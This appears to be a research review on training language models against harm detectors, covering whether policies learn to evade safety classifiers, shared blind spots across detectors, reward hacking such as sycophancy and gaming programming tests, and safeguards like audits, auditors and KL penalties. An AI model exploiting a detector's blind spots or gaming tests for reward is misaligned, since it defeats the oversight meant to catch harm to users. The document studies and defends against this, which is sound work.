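Suppose 2% of a policy's outputs are violations and a detector catches 95% of them, so caught violations make up 1.9% of outputs and missed violations 0.1%. If training cuts caught violations to 0.19% and leaves missed ones at 0.1%, total violations fall from 2% to 0.29% of outputs. The detector's true positive rate also falls, from 95% to about 66%, which can make it look as if the policy has learned to evade the detector, even though no more violations get past it than before.

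If missed violations instead rise to 0.3%, three times as much harm gets past the detector. Total harm still falls, to 0.49%, and the true positive rate drops to 39%. In both cases, there is less harm and the detector catches a smaller share of it.

Lee and colleagues call the pattern *concentration* when the remaining harm shrinks but the detector misses a growing share of it, and *escape* when the amount of missed harm grows.

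### Measuring missed harm during training

To find out which pattern occurs, Lee and colleagues trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO for 300 steps. The 12,000 training prompts were 40% harmful, 30% borderline and 30% ordinary requests. On harmful prompts, the main reward was one minus Jev's probability of harm. On borderline and ordinary prompts, it was one minus the probability that the answer was a refusal, which discouraged the policies from refusing everything.

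Jev's developers trained it to give calibrated probabilities, so about 10% of the outputs it rates at 10% should be harmful. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and power seeking. It achieved a median AUC of 0.886 with a single general question and no further training.

Lee and colleagues defined Jev's confidence as the probability of harm or one minus that probability, whichever was larger. They set a cut-off of 0.93, the lowest at which at least 95% of its confident verdicts on 100 labelled examples were right. A confident miss is a violation to which Jev assigns a probability of harm of at most 7%. In the test before training, Jev had confident misses on 30 of 267 harmful answers, or 11.2%. A cut-off of 0.99 would have reduced this to 1.9%, but Jev's confidence would have been below the cut-off for 63% of all answers.

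During training, two reference judges also scored the outputs but did not affect the reward. The main one was the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, and the other was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. An answer counted as missed harm if a reference judge labeled it harmful and Jev confidently passed it. Harmful answers for which Jev's verdict was uncertain didn't count as missed, so the missed share is not exactly one minus the true positive rate.

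The researchers compared the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299. No run used a prompt twice, so the two periods contain different prompts. The researchers estimated the resulting uncertainty by resampling prompts.

### What happened to missed harm

The table shows six of the Llama runs, with two random seeds for each reward. The first three columns of results use Qwen3Guard as the reference. Total and missed harm are percentages of all answers to harmful prompts.

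| Reward | Total harm | Missed harm | Missed share of harm | Missed harm according to gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability, seed 1 | 10.3 → 3.0 | 1.48 → 0.54 | 14% → 18% | 0.70 → 0.44 |
| Jev's probability, seed 2 | 13.9 → 4.0 | 1.74 → 1.30 | 12.5% → 32% | 1.12 → 0.72 |
| Jev's yes-or-no verdict, seed 1 | 17.1 → 16.5 | 2.41 → 3.93 | 14% → 24% | 1.42 → 1.98 |
| Jev's yes-or-no verdict, seed 2 | 19.5 → 12.4 | 2.00 → 3.74 | 10% → 30% | 1.49 → 2.16 |
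| WildGuard's probability, seed 1 | 8.8 → 0.4 | 0.27 → 0.21 | 3% → 55% | 0.95 → 2.01 |
| WildGuard's probability, seed 2 | 10.1 → 0.6 | 0.16 → 0.21 | 1.5% → 33% | 1.18 → 1.54 |

When Jev's probability was the reward, the result was mostly concentration, meaning that missed harm fell but made up a larger share of the harm that remained. Lee and colleagues ran 11 such experiments across both policies, two versions of Jev and several training settings. Measured by Qwen3Guard, missed harm fell in all 11, significantly in seven, and its share of the remaining harm rose in nine. Measured by gpt-oss, missed harm fell in 10. In the first run in the table, missed harm fell by 64% and all other harm by 72%.

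A likely reason these policies didn't escape is that violations brought no extra reward. A missed violation earned no more than a harmless answer with the same score, whereas the labellers in Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector experiments preferred an undetected lie to the truth. The KL penalty doesn't explain the result. By the end of training in the main setting, the median divergence was 0.27 to 0.40 nats per token, or very roughly 30 nats for a 100-token answer, and 1.4 nats would have been enough to raise missed harm from 1.48% to half of all answers.

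Safety training made the policies' answers less helpful. In the two main Llama runs, another model rated the trained policy's answers better than the original model's only 23% and 34% of the time. When the researchers added a reward for helpfulness on harmless prompts, these rates rose to 59% and 53%, and missed harm still fell to 0.47% in both runs.

The results were less clear when Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with WildGuard, an open harm classifier, and the reference judges disagreed. By Qwen3Guard's ratings, missed harm stayed close to 0.2%, with no sign of escape. By gpt-oss's ratings, it rose in both runs, including a significant increase from 0.95% to 2.01% in one. Qwen3Guard rated only 18 of the 310 answers behind that increase as unsafe. Even by gpt-oss's ratings, total harm in that run fell from about 10% to 3%. Results on two benchmarks of harmful requests were also mixed. Both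 policies complied less often than the original model on HarmBench, but their answers were rated more harmful on StrongREJECT.

### Graded and yes-or-no rewards

The clearest escape came from a small change to the reward, which replaced Jev's probability with a yes-or-no verdict at a threshold of one half. Missed harm then rose significantly in both runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. HarmBench, a standard benchmark, would not have revealed this increase, because harmful compliance on it fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%.

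Lee and colleagues point to how rarely a yes-or-no reward provides a training signal. For harmful prompts, all eight answers earned the same reward in 92% of the groups, compared with 70% to 75% under the probability reward. GRPO learns nothing from such groups. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the usual training curves can look stable while this happens.

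The missing signal may matter most inside the blind spot. Suppose the detector assigns a harm probability of 0.01 to seven refusals in a group and 0.05 to the eighth answer, a violation it misses. Under the yes-or-no reward, all eight earn 1 and every advantage is zero. Under the probability reward, the refusals earn 0.99 and the violation earns 0.95. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which is also small here, so the violation gets an advantage of −2.65. A graded reward can therefore reduce even harm that the detector confidently misses, as long as the detector gives it a slightly higher harm probability than harmless answers. If the detector gave it a slightly lower one, the graded reward would make it more common.

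Lee and colleagues add that when a group with yes-or-no rewards provided a signal, the signal was larger. The standard deviation of rewards within such a group was about 0.41 early in training, compared with 0.06 for the probability reward. But their version of GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so most of the difference in size should disappear before the update.

A sparse signal could explain why missed harm didn't fall, but it doesn't directly explain why it rose. Missed violations may have taken the place of caught ones. If the policy had only produced less caught harm and kept the rest of its answers in proportion, missed harm over all prompts would have risen by no more than 0.2 points. The rise could be larger without any new behaviour if missed violations were already the main alternative to caught ones on the most dangerous prompts, but Lee and colleagues didn't measure this.

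Other runs also fit the explanation poorly. When GPT-4o-mini, instead of Jev, supplied the yes-or-no verdicts, 85% to 88% of groups provided no signal. Missed harm rose in both Llama runs, though not significantly, and fell slightly in both Qwen runs. In another variant, GPT-4o-mini judged only the answers that Jev was unsure about. Signals were then almost as common on Llama as under the probability reward, but missed harm again rose, though not significantly. The researchers didn't train Qwen on Jev's yes-or-no verdicts or test rewards with three or five levels.

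The increase was significant only for medical and mental-health prompts, where it was 5.2 and 6.7 points in the two runs. These prompts made up about a tenth of the harmful prompts and accounted for a little over a third of the total rise. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, and the change on these prompts was not significant when measured with gpt-oss.

In work on factual accuracy, yes-or-no rewards have done better than graded ones. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave an answer a reward of 1 only if a checker found no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved documents. This reduced false claims by 39.3% and lowered the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, by 1.4%. A graded reward for the share of correct claims reduced false claims less and lowered the AlpacaEval score by 22.8%. Chen and colleagues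 argue that graded rewards give partial credit for changes in style.

The two findings are compatible because small differences in a graded score help when they reflect real differences in harm or accuracy, but do damage when they reflect style. The yes-or-no rewards also differed in strictness. A single contradiction lost the reward in Chen and colleagues' setup, while an answer that Jev rated 49% likely to be harmful still earned the full reward.

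### Other policies trained with harm classifiers

Several other studies have used harm classifiers or language models as safety rewards. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) used Qwen3Guard to reward both safe answers and compliance with sensitive but acceptable requests. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) relied mainly on WildGuard's labels. *SAVeR²* (2026) had GPT-4o grade answers during training and checked its grades against people's. In one test, this training raised a model's safety score from 84% to 100%.

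OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) combines a graded safety score and a helpfulness score into one reward. An answer with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however helpful it is. But if the safety score misses a violation, the answer can get a higher reward than a safe answer that helps the user less. Such a reward could encourage policies to escape detection, an incentive that Lee and colleagues' main experiments lacked.

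A total safety score can't distinguish concentration from escape, and it depends on the judge. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives results from two outside judges for the policy trained with its combined reward for safety and helpfulness. With thinking mode off, training reduced unsafe answers by 74% according to one judge and 95% according to the other.

### Do different detectors miss the same violations?

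A second detector can reveal harm that the first missed only if it doesn't make the same mistakes. Lee and colleagues compared Jev with two open classifiers, adjusting the cut-offs so that each detector classed the same share of answers as uncertain. Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 10.9% of the harmful answers and WildGuard 12.4%. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, each would have missed three or four of Jev's 30 confident misses. Llama Guard 3 actually missed 15 and WildGuard 16.

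Detectors can share misses like this even if they often disagree elsewhere, so low overall agreement doesn't guarantee that one will catch what another misses. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three harm classifiers and reported Cohen's kappa values between 0.47 and 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Jev also shares errors with language models, although it returns only probabilities and they can reason before giving a verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had Jev and three language models rate essays, dialogues and other texts. On Jev's 84 most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' 252 verdicts matched Jev's wrong answer, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. These were ratings of quality rather than harm, so the figures may not carry over to safety.

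Using several judges may add less information than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use the formula

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. On 300 pairs of answers from a safety dataset, the errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.60. The three judges therefore provided about as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average single judge, at 71%. Adding other models, including five weaker open ones with less similar errors, raised the majority vote's accuracy to 71.3%.

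Mistakes in the labels could produce some of this correlation, because all the judges that disagree with a wrong label are counted as making the same error. Hossain and colleagues tested this on another dataset with ten open judges. Reversing up to 10% of the labels at random raised the correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. Random mistakes therefore don't seem to explain much of the correlation, but people's disagreements about harm aren't random.

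### What counts as a miss when people disagree?

To measure missed harm, someone has to decide which answers are harmful. The test set on which Jev missed 30 of 267 violations comes from *WildGuard* (2024). Three people labelled each answer and the majority decided, but they agreed only moderately on whether answers were harmful (kappa = 0.50).

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) gives an example of how much this can matter. Two people labelled the same 1,050 pairs of prompts and answers and agreed on 92.6% of them. The first marked 161 pairs as harmful and the second marked 103, which implies that 93 pairs were marked by both. A detector that perfectly copied the second person would miss no violations by that person's labels, but it would miss 68 of the 161 violations (42%) by the first person's.

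Disagreement also depends on the kind of harm. In *DisaBench* (2026), which studies harm to disabled people, annotators disagreed on 27% of answers. They agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping, and least about pity. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) asked people to relabel prompts that a classifier had labeled with low confidence, and the new labels matched the old ones for only 72%. But people also disagreed about answers that Jev had passed with high confidence, so a detector's confidence doesn't always identify the disputed cases.

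Lee and colleagues had two annotators label 200 answers from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs with the probability reward. The sample included 60 answers that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had rated either unsafe or controversial, a label for cases on which reasonable policies may differ. Of these 60, only 13.3% had a final human label of harmful, though 33.3% were called harmful by at least one annotator. Overall, the annotators' kappa was 0.21, and one designated annotator's label settled most disagreements. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which studied answers to adversarial attacks, also found that automated judges reported much more harm than people confirmed.

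The audit found ten confident misses, but the two annotators disagreed about whether each one was harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and missed the other nine. Even the strongest models may share Jev's blind spot, or their judgments of harm may be closer to those of the annotator who didn't object. Ten disputed answers aren't enough to decide between these explanations.

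The audit also shows that the main measure of missed harm was wrong in both directions. The measure counted only answers that Qwen3Guard rated unsafe. The sample contained 18 such answers, but only two had a final human label of harmful. The measure also left out eight of the ten confirmed misses, because Qwen3Guard had not rated them unsafe. Lee and colleagues estimate that the reference judges overstated missed harm seven- to ninefold.

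A constant error would change the estimated amount of missed harm but not its trend during training. In the main run, estimated missed harm fell by a factor of 2.7, so real missed harm would have stayed level only if the share of flagged answers that people confirmed had risen by the same factor. For the yes-or-no reward, the increase in missed harm would disappear if the confirmed share had fallen by 39% in one run and 47% in the other. The audit can't rule out such changes because it included no answers from early in training or from the runs with yes-or-no rewards.

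## What limits the exploitation of missed violations?

A policy can learn to exploit a missed violation only if four conditions hold. The violation must earn the reward meant for a harmless output, the detector's error must depend on a property of the output, the policy must produce that property often enough in training, and doing so must earn more reward than honest compliance. A safeguard can work by removing any one of these conditions, but the evidence for most safeguards is limited. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each with one task or a few models.

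### Limits on divergence

A KL penalty limits how common a violation can become. The penalty grows as an output becomes more likely than under the reference policy, until it cancels any extra reward the output earns. Findings on how well this works seem to conflict. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect on the true score as stopping training early. Cundy and Gleave found that a strong penalty kept policies honest, while Kwa and colleagues proved that a penalty can fail completely if errors have heavy tails.

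Early stopping limits how far a policy moves but doesn't steer it toward better outputs. This can preserve honesty if the policy starts out mostly honest, as Cundy and Gleave's did, so their result is compatible with Gao and colleagues'. The table shows why the strength of the penalty matters, using the ideal solution for a reference policy with 90% safe answers, 9% caught violations and 1% missed violations, which earn rewards of 1, −1 and 2 respectively.

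| β | Caught violations | Missed violations | All violations | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 9.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 3.5% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.2% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 7.6% | 7.7% | 1.07 |
| 0.25 | under 0.01% | 37.8% | 37.8% | 1.38 |

As the penalty weakens, missed violations replace caught ones. Total violations are lowest near β = 1, but the average reward rises with every row of the table, so a developer who sees only the reward can't tell which penalty is best.

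Kwa and colleagues' result doesn't contradict this, because it requires rewards without an upper limit, and the rewards in the table can't exceed 2.

A strong penalty also holds back useful changes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained policies against a single reward model that had learned from partly wrong labels. A penalty weight of 0.2 stopped the true score from falling late in training, but the final score was significantly lower than with safeguards that needed a weaker penalty.

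### How much optimization can the labels support?

The right limit on divergence also depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied a reward model trained on M comparisons between pairs of responses and a policy that may move at most K nats from its reference policy. They proved that

gain in average true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

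where σ is the standard deviation of true reward across responses and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain therefore grows roughly with the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller.

The divergence bound starts from a policy that chooses responses without knowing their rewards, so its average gain is zero. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy whose divergence from this one is at most K nats can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 on average, for any positive t. This limit is lowest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

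The data bound comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. A policy can therefore do no better than choose the best relevant response that appeared in a comparison. The expected maximum of that many normal variables gives the limit σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

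Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to these limits. If the developer takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair, the comparisons rank them all, and the policy can choose the highest-ranked relevant response that its divergence budget allows. Because the logarithm of √M is half that of M, the policy's gain falls short of the upper bound by at most a factor of about 1.4 when K and M are large. The same growth holds if the labels contain random errors, though it may take more data to appear.

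Suppose a developer increases the number of comparisons, M, from 10,000 to a million. Log M rises from 9.2 to 13.8, so the data bound rises by a factor of √1.5, or about 22%. The divergence worth allowing rises by about 4.6 nats. Any further divergence can't raise the limit on the gain, but it can still bring the policy closer to the reward model's errors.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true scores. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by the large model. They then used each smaller model for best-of-n sampling, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest true score. A straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these scores, and about 95% to 96% when a third of the labels were wrong. For the smallest model, a line in log M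 fitted almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%), so the evidence that the scores grow slowly is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

The experiments selected or reweighted the reference policy's responses and didn't train a policy. The law also limits only the improvement in average reward, not the harm from a policy that exceeds its budget. A normal distribution describes safety poorly if most outputs are harmless and a few are very harmful. In practice, more labels of the same kind for a safety detector justify only slightly more optimization.

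### What a training record can't reveal

More computing power can't make up for missing information either. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor, however careful, can reliably find the wrongly rewarded violations from the record of a training run alone, even when that record includes the prompts, outputs, verdicts, gradients and weights.

The proof compares a world in which every output the checker accepts is correct with one in which some accepted outputs are errors. The checker, the starting policy and all random choices are the same in both. At the first step, the prompt, the policy's answer, the checker's verdict and the weight update are therefore the same too. This also holds at every later step, so the two records are identical. A monitor that raises an alarm in the world with errors must also raise one in the world without them, so its detection rate equals its false alarm rate.

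Even if we know that some accepted outputs are wrong, we can't tell from the record which ones. Moya and colleagues show that no training method that uses only the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers. The record would be the same if the correct and incorrect outputs were swapped, so an update that removes errors in one case would remove correct answers in the other. This limit applies to KL penalties, since they depend only on the policy and the checker's reward.

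The proof rules out guarantees that hold for every possible pattern of errors, but some monitors may still work. A person who reads the outputs and recognizes a dangerous instruction adds information that isn't in the record, as does a second detector trained on other data. Monitoring only reward curves or divergence adds no such information.

### Audits with true labels

An audit establishes whether an output that passed the detector is actually safe. It can remove the incentive to exploit missed violations by lowering their reward below that of safe outputs. A graded reward can do this only if the detector assigns missed violations at least a slightly higher probability of harm than safe outputs, whereas an audit works even if the detector scores both the same.

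Moya and colleagues use audits to correct each update in four steps:

1. Audit some of the outputs that the checker accepted.
2. Calculate which change to the weights would lower the probability of the audited errors fastest.
3. Remove the part of this change that would affect the overall pass rate.
4. Add what remains, multiplied by a chosen strength λ, to the ordinary update.

The third step protects safe outputs that a correction could otherwise suppress because they resemble the audited violations. Every output that passes is either safe or a missed violation, so if a correction lowers the probability of missed violations without changing the pass rate, the probability of safe outputs that pass must rise by the same amount.

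The correction succeeds only if it is stronger than the reward's pressure toward errors. Under the theorem's assumptions, the share of errors among accepted outputs eventually falls to at most D/(4λκ), where D is an upper bound on that pressure and κ measures how effectively the correction acts on errors. Doubling λ halves this maximum share if D and κ stay the same. The theorem assumes exact gradients, a checker that never rejects correct answers, and audits that cover every error the policy produces. Partial audits can also work if the audited errors point the correction in roughly the right direction.

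Moya and colleagues first tested the correction on contextual bandits, simple problems in which a policy makes one choice in each situation. Without audits, correctness improved during training when 10% of accepted choices were initially errors. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. In a test with a neural network, the correction reduced errors and increased correct choices. A version without the third step at first reduced both.

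They then trained a 500-million-parameter language model to transform sequences of digits, using a checker that examined only part of each answer. Of the policy's initial training examples, 30% were correct answers and another 30% were wrong answers that the checker accepted. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% when only a quarter were.

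Egashira and colleagues needed an exact checker at every second step to prevent collapse. Moya and colleagues' method may need fewer true labels because it actively reduces the errors it finds. However, the two experiments used different tasks and errors, so they don't establish this.

Errors were very common in the language-model test. If instead only 1 in 1,000 passed outputs were a missed violation, auditing a quarter of 76,800 passed outputs would take 19,200 labels and find about 19 violations. Choosing audits at random and weighting each violation found by the inverse of its chance of selection gives an unbiased estimate of the correction, but with so few violations the estimate would be very noisy. The labels may also be wrong, since people often disagree about harm.

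Targeting audits can reduce the work they require. Gupta and Joshi report that checking 16 sampled programs per task predicted where weak programming tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the wrongly granted reward. This worked because the errors were specific to particular tasks. A shortcut based on style could affect every prompt, so a developer would have to look for it differently.

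### Retraining the detector

A developer can also use the labels to retrain the detector so that it no longer passes outputs for having the property a policy has learned to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a language model that judged mathematical answers. After the model was fine-tuned on patterns it had wrongly accepted, the number of errors it accepted during policy training, averaged over ten runs, fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight earlier collapses recurred. But a new search still found patterns that the retrained judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

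In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared retraining with other safeguards. They first trained an adversary, a policy that searched for outputs that got undeserved reward from a fixed reward model. At the same time, they trained an auditor, a classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations, to recognize those outputs. They then used the adversary's outputs to retrain the reward model or, in their main method, reduced the reward for any output the auditor flagged as suspicious.

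The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy is how often the model gave up a correct answer when a user disagreed, and gaming is how often it exploited programming tests instead of solving the problem.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Gaming | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| No safeguard | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
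| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Retrained reward model | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

All four safeguards reduced exploitation, but only the auditor did so with almost no loss of helpfulness. Beigi and colleagues argue that retraining is a one-time repair that a policy can eventually get around, while the auditor acts throughout training. But they kept the auditor fixed while training the final policy, so a policy trained for longer might find its errors too. The auditor's advantage may come from the activations it reads. On 1,000 high-scoring outputs, half of them exploitative, the reward model's average scores for the two halves were nearly equal, at 0.91 and 0.89, while the auditor's were 0.89 for the genuine outputs and 0.21 for the exploitative ones.

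The auditor worked best on the kind of exploitation it was trained on. In a separate test, an auditor trained on gaming reduced gaming from 61.3% to 19.6%, while one trained on sycophancy reduced it only to 48.2%. A safety detector retrained on one kind of missed violation is likely to work best on that kind too.

Repeatedly retraining the detector on the policy's current outputs would address this exploitation if the new labels were right. In the experiments on detectors that read activations, refitting the detectors after every update reduced harmful compliance. But if labellers don't recognize a violation, retraining teaches the detector to keep passing it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that evaluators and policies that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots instead of eliminating them.

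### Combining several detectors

If detectors make different mistakes, one may catch a violation that another misses. Coste and colleagues tested this with groups of five reward models, trained on the same data but with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. A separate model with 7 billion parameters supplied the true score, and in the harder tests a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

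With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the true score didn't fall under either the lowest of the five reward models' scores or the disagreement penalty. It fell under the simple average when labels were noisy, because one model's large overestimate can raise the average. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced the fall but eliminated it only with a KL penalty of weight 0.01. That is a twentieth of the weight a single reward model needed, and it didn't notably reduce performance.

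Training several reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used less by giving one model three output heads, and this model performed about as well as three separate ones.

The cautious way to combine safety detectors is to use the highest probability of harm that any of them gives. This catches a violation only if at least one of them detects it. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, Llama Guard 3 shared half of Jev's confident misses, so the two together would still confidently miss 5.6% of harmful answers, instead of the 1.2% expected if their errors were independent. False alarms would also increase, because an answer would need to pass both detectors.

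Judges from different companies can still make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared the verdicts of nine language models from seven families with the majority view of 100 people on whether one statement followed from another. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine provided as much evidence as 2.18 independent judges would. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error rates were predicted to reach about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

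More judges wouldn't have helped much, because at this correlation even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. Better methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when Kohli gave them access to the correct answers. These were tests of language understanding, not safety, and human annotators also disagreed on some items.

Training the same model again with another random seed adds little diversity. Hossain and colleagues found error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, cite similar evidence from Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles of reward models worked better if the models already differed before fine-tuning. But even those models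 shared some errors, which policies could still exploit.

Afrin and Shihab explain this by splitting each judge's error into a part all judges share and a part specific to that judge. Averaging the judges' scores shrinks the specific part but leaves the shared part unchanged. Disagreement between judges measures only the specific part, so a policy that exploits a shared error can receive confident, unanimous approval. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores can reveal the shared part without outside evidence of quality. Moya and colleagues prove a similar result for a single checker.

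One experiment found a modest benefit from combining reward models. It used up to five of them to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Using all five raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over a single model, and more elaborate ways of combining their scores did not do clearly better than a plain average. The model that wrote the answers was so weak that only 41% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32.

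*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports averaging reward models by proving how fast the average improves as a developer adds models from different training runs. But long training can still exploit errors the models share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator, but accuracy on mathematics problems still fell late in training while the reward kept rising.

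### Choosing which errors to repair

A developer who can't repair every error has to decide which ones matter most. Li and colleagues tested this with their small multiplication model. They taught it one wrong answer that the checker accepted on every prompt, and others that were each accepted on only one prompt. They then compared repairing the checker to reject the shared answer with repairing it to reject the scattered ones. Both repairs removed the same number of accepted prompt-answer pairs, so an ordinary validation would have rated the repaired checkers equally.

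At the learning rate a developer would probably choose, accuracy after training was 98.7% with the shared error repaired and 90.9% with the scattered errors repaired. At three times that learning rate, the gap grew from 8 to 38 points. The checker's reward was at least 0.973 in every case and did not reflect the difference.

With a simpler policy that had separate parameters for each prompt instead of a transformer, the gap was only 6 points. Most of the 38-point gap seems to depend on weights that all prompts share. At the lower learning rate, sharing explained little of the gap. The model was tiny and the researchers had planted the errors, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models. For a safety detector, the result suggests fixing a shortcut that works across many prompts before a larger number of isolated misses, especially if the policy already produces the violations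 it lets through.

### What a validation report should contain

Accuracy before training is a poor guide to how a detector will perform as a reward. Gupta and Joshi give the example of an answer checker that was far more accurate than a standard one on fixed data but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. They propose a reporting protocol for checkers, and most of it applies to safety detectors. A validation report for a detector that a policy will train against should include:

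- **The detector as used.** This means its version, its threshold, how much of each output it reads, and whether the reward uses its score or its verdict.
- **Both error rates on the policy's own outputs.** The report should give the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately, with margins of error, at the start and end of a trial run. It should also give the amount of missed harm, because the miss rate can rise while that amount falls.
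- **The structure of the errors.** Miss rates for each kind of harm, style and format can reveal a shortcut that an average hides.
- **The results of a deliberate search for misses.** The report should state how much effort the search took and how often it succeeded, including after any retraining.
- **An independent measure of harm.** A judge that plays no part in the reward should score outputs throughout training, and people should check a sample from both early and late in the run. The report should also say how often those people agreed.
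- **The optimization pressure.** The training method, the reward for each outcome, the KL penalty and the final divergence determine which policies the results apply to. Results from several random seeds and more than one model family would show how much the outcome varies.

The number of violations used to measure a miss rate is as important as the rate. A detector that misses none of 300 violations could still have a true miss rate of 1%, since a detector with that rate would catch all 300 about 5% of the time. If 3% of a trained policy's answers are harmful, finding 300 violations means labelling about 10,000 answers. Testing each important kind of violation this thoroughly would mean labelling many more.
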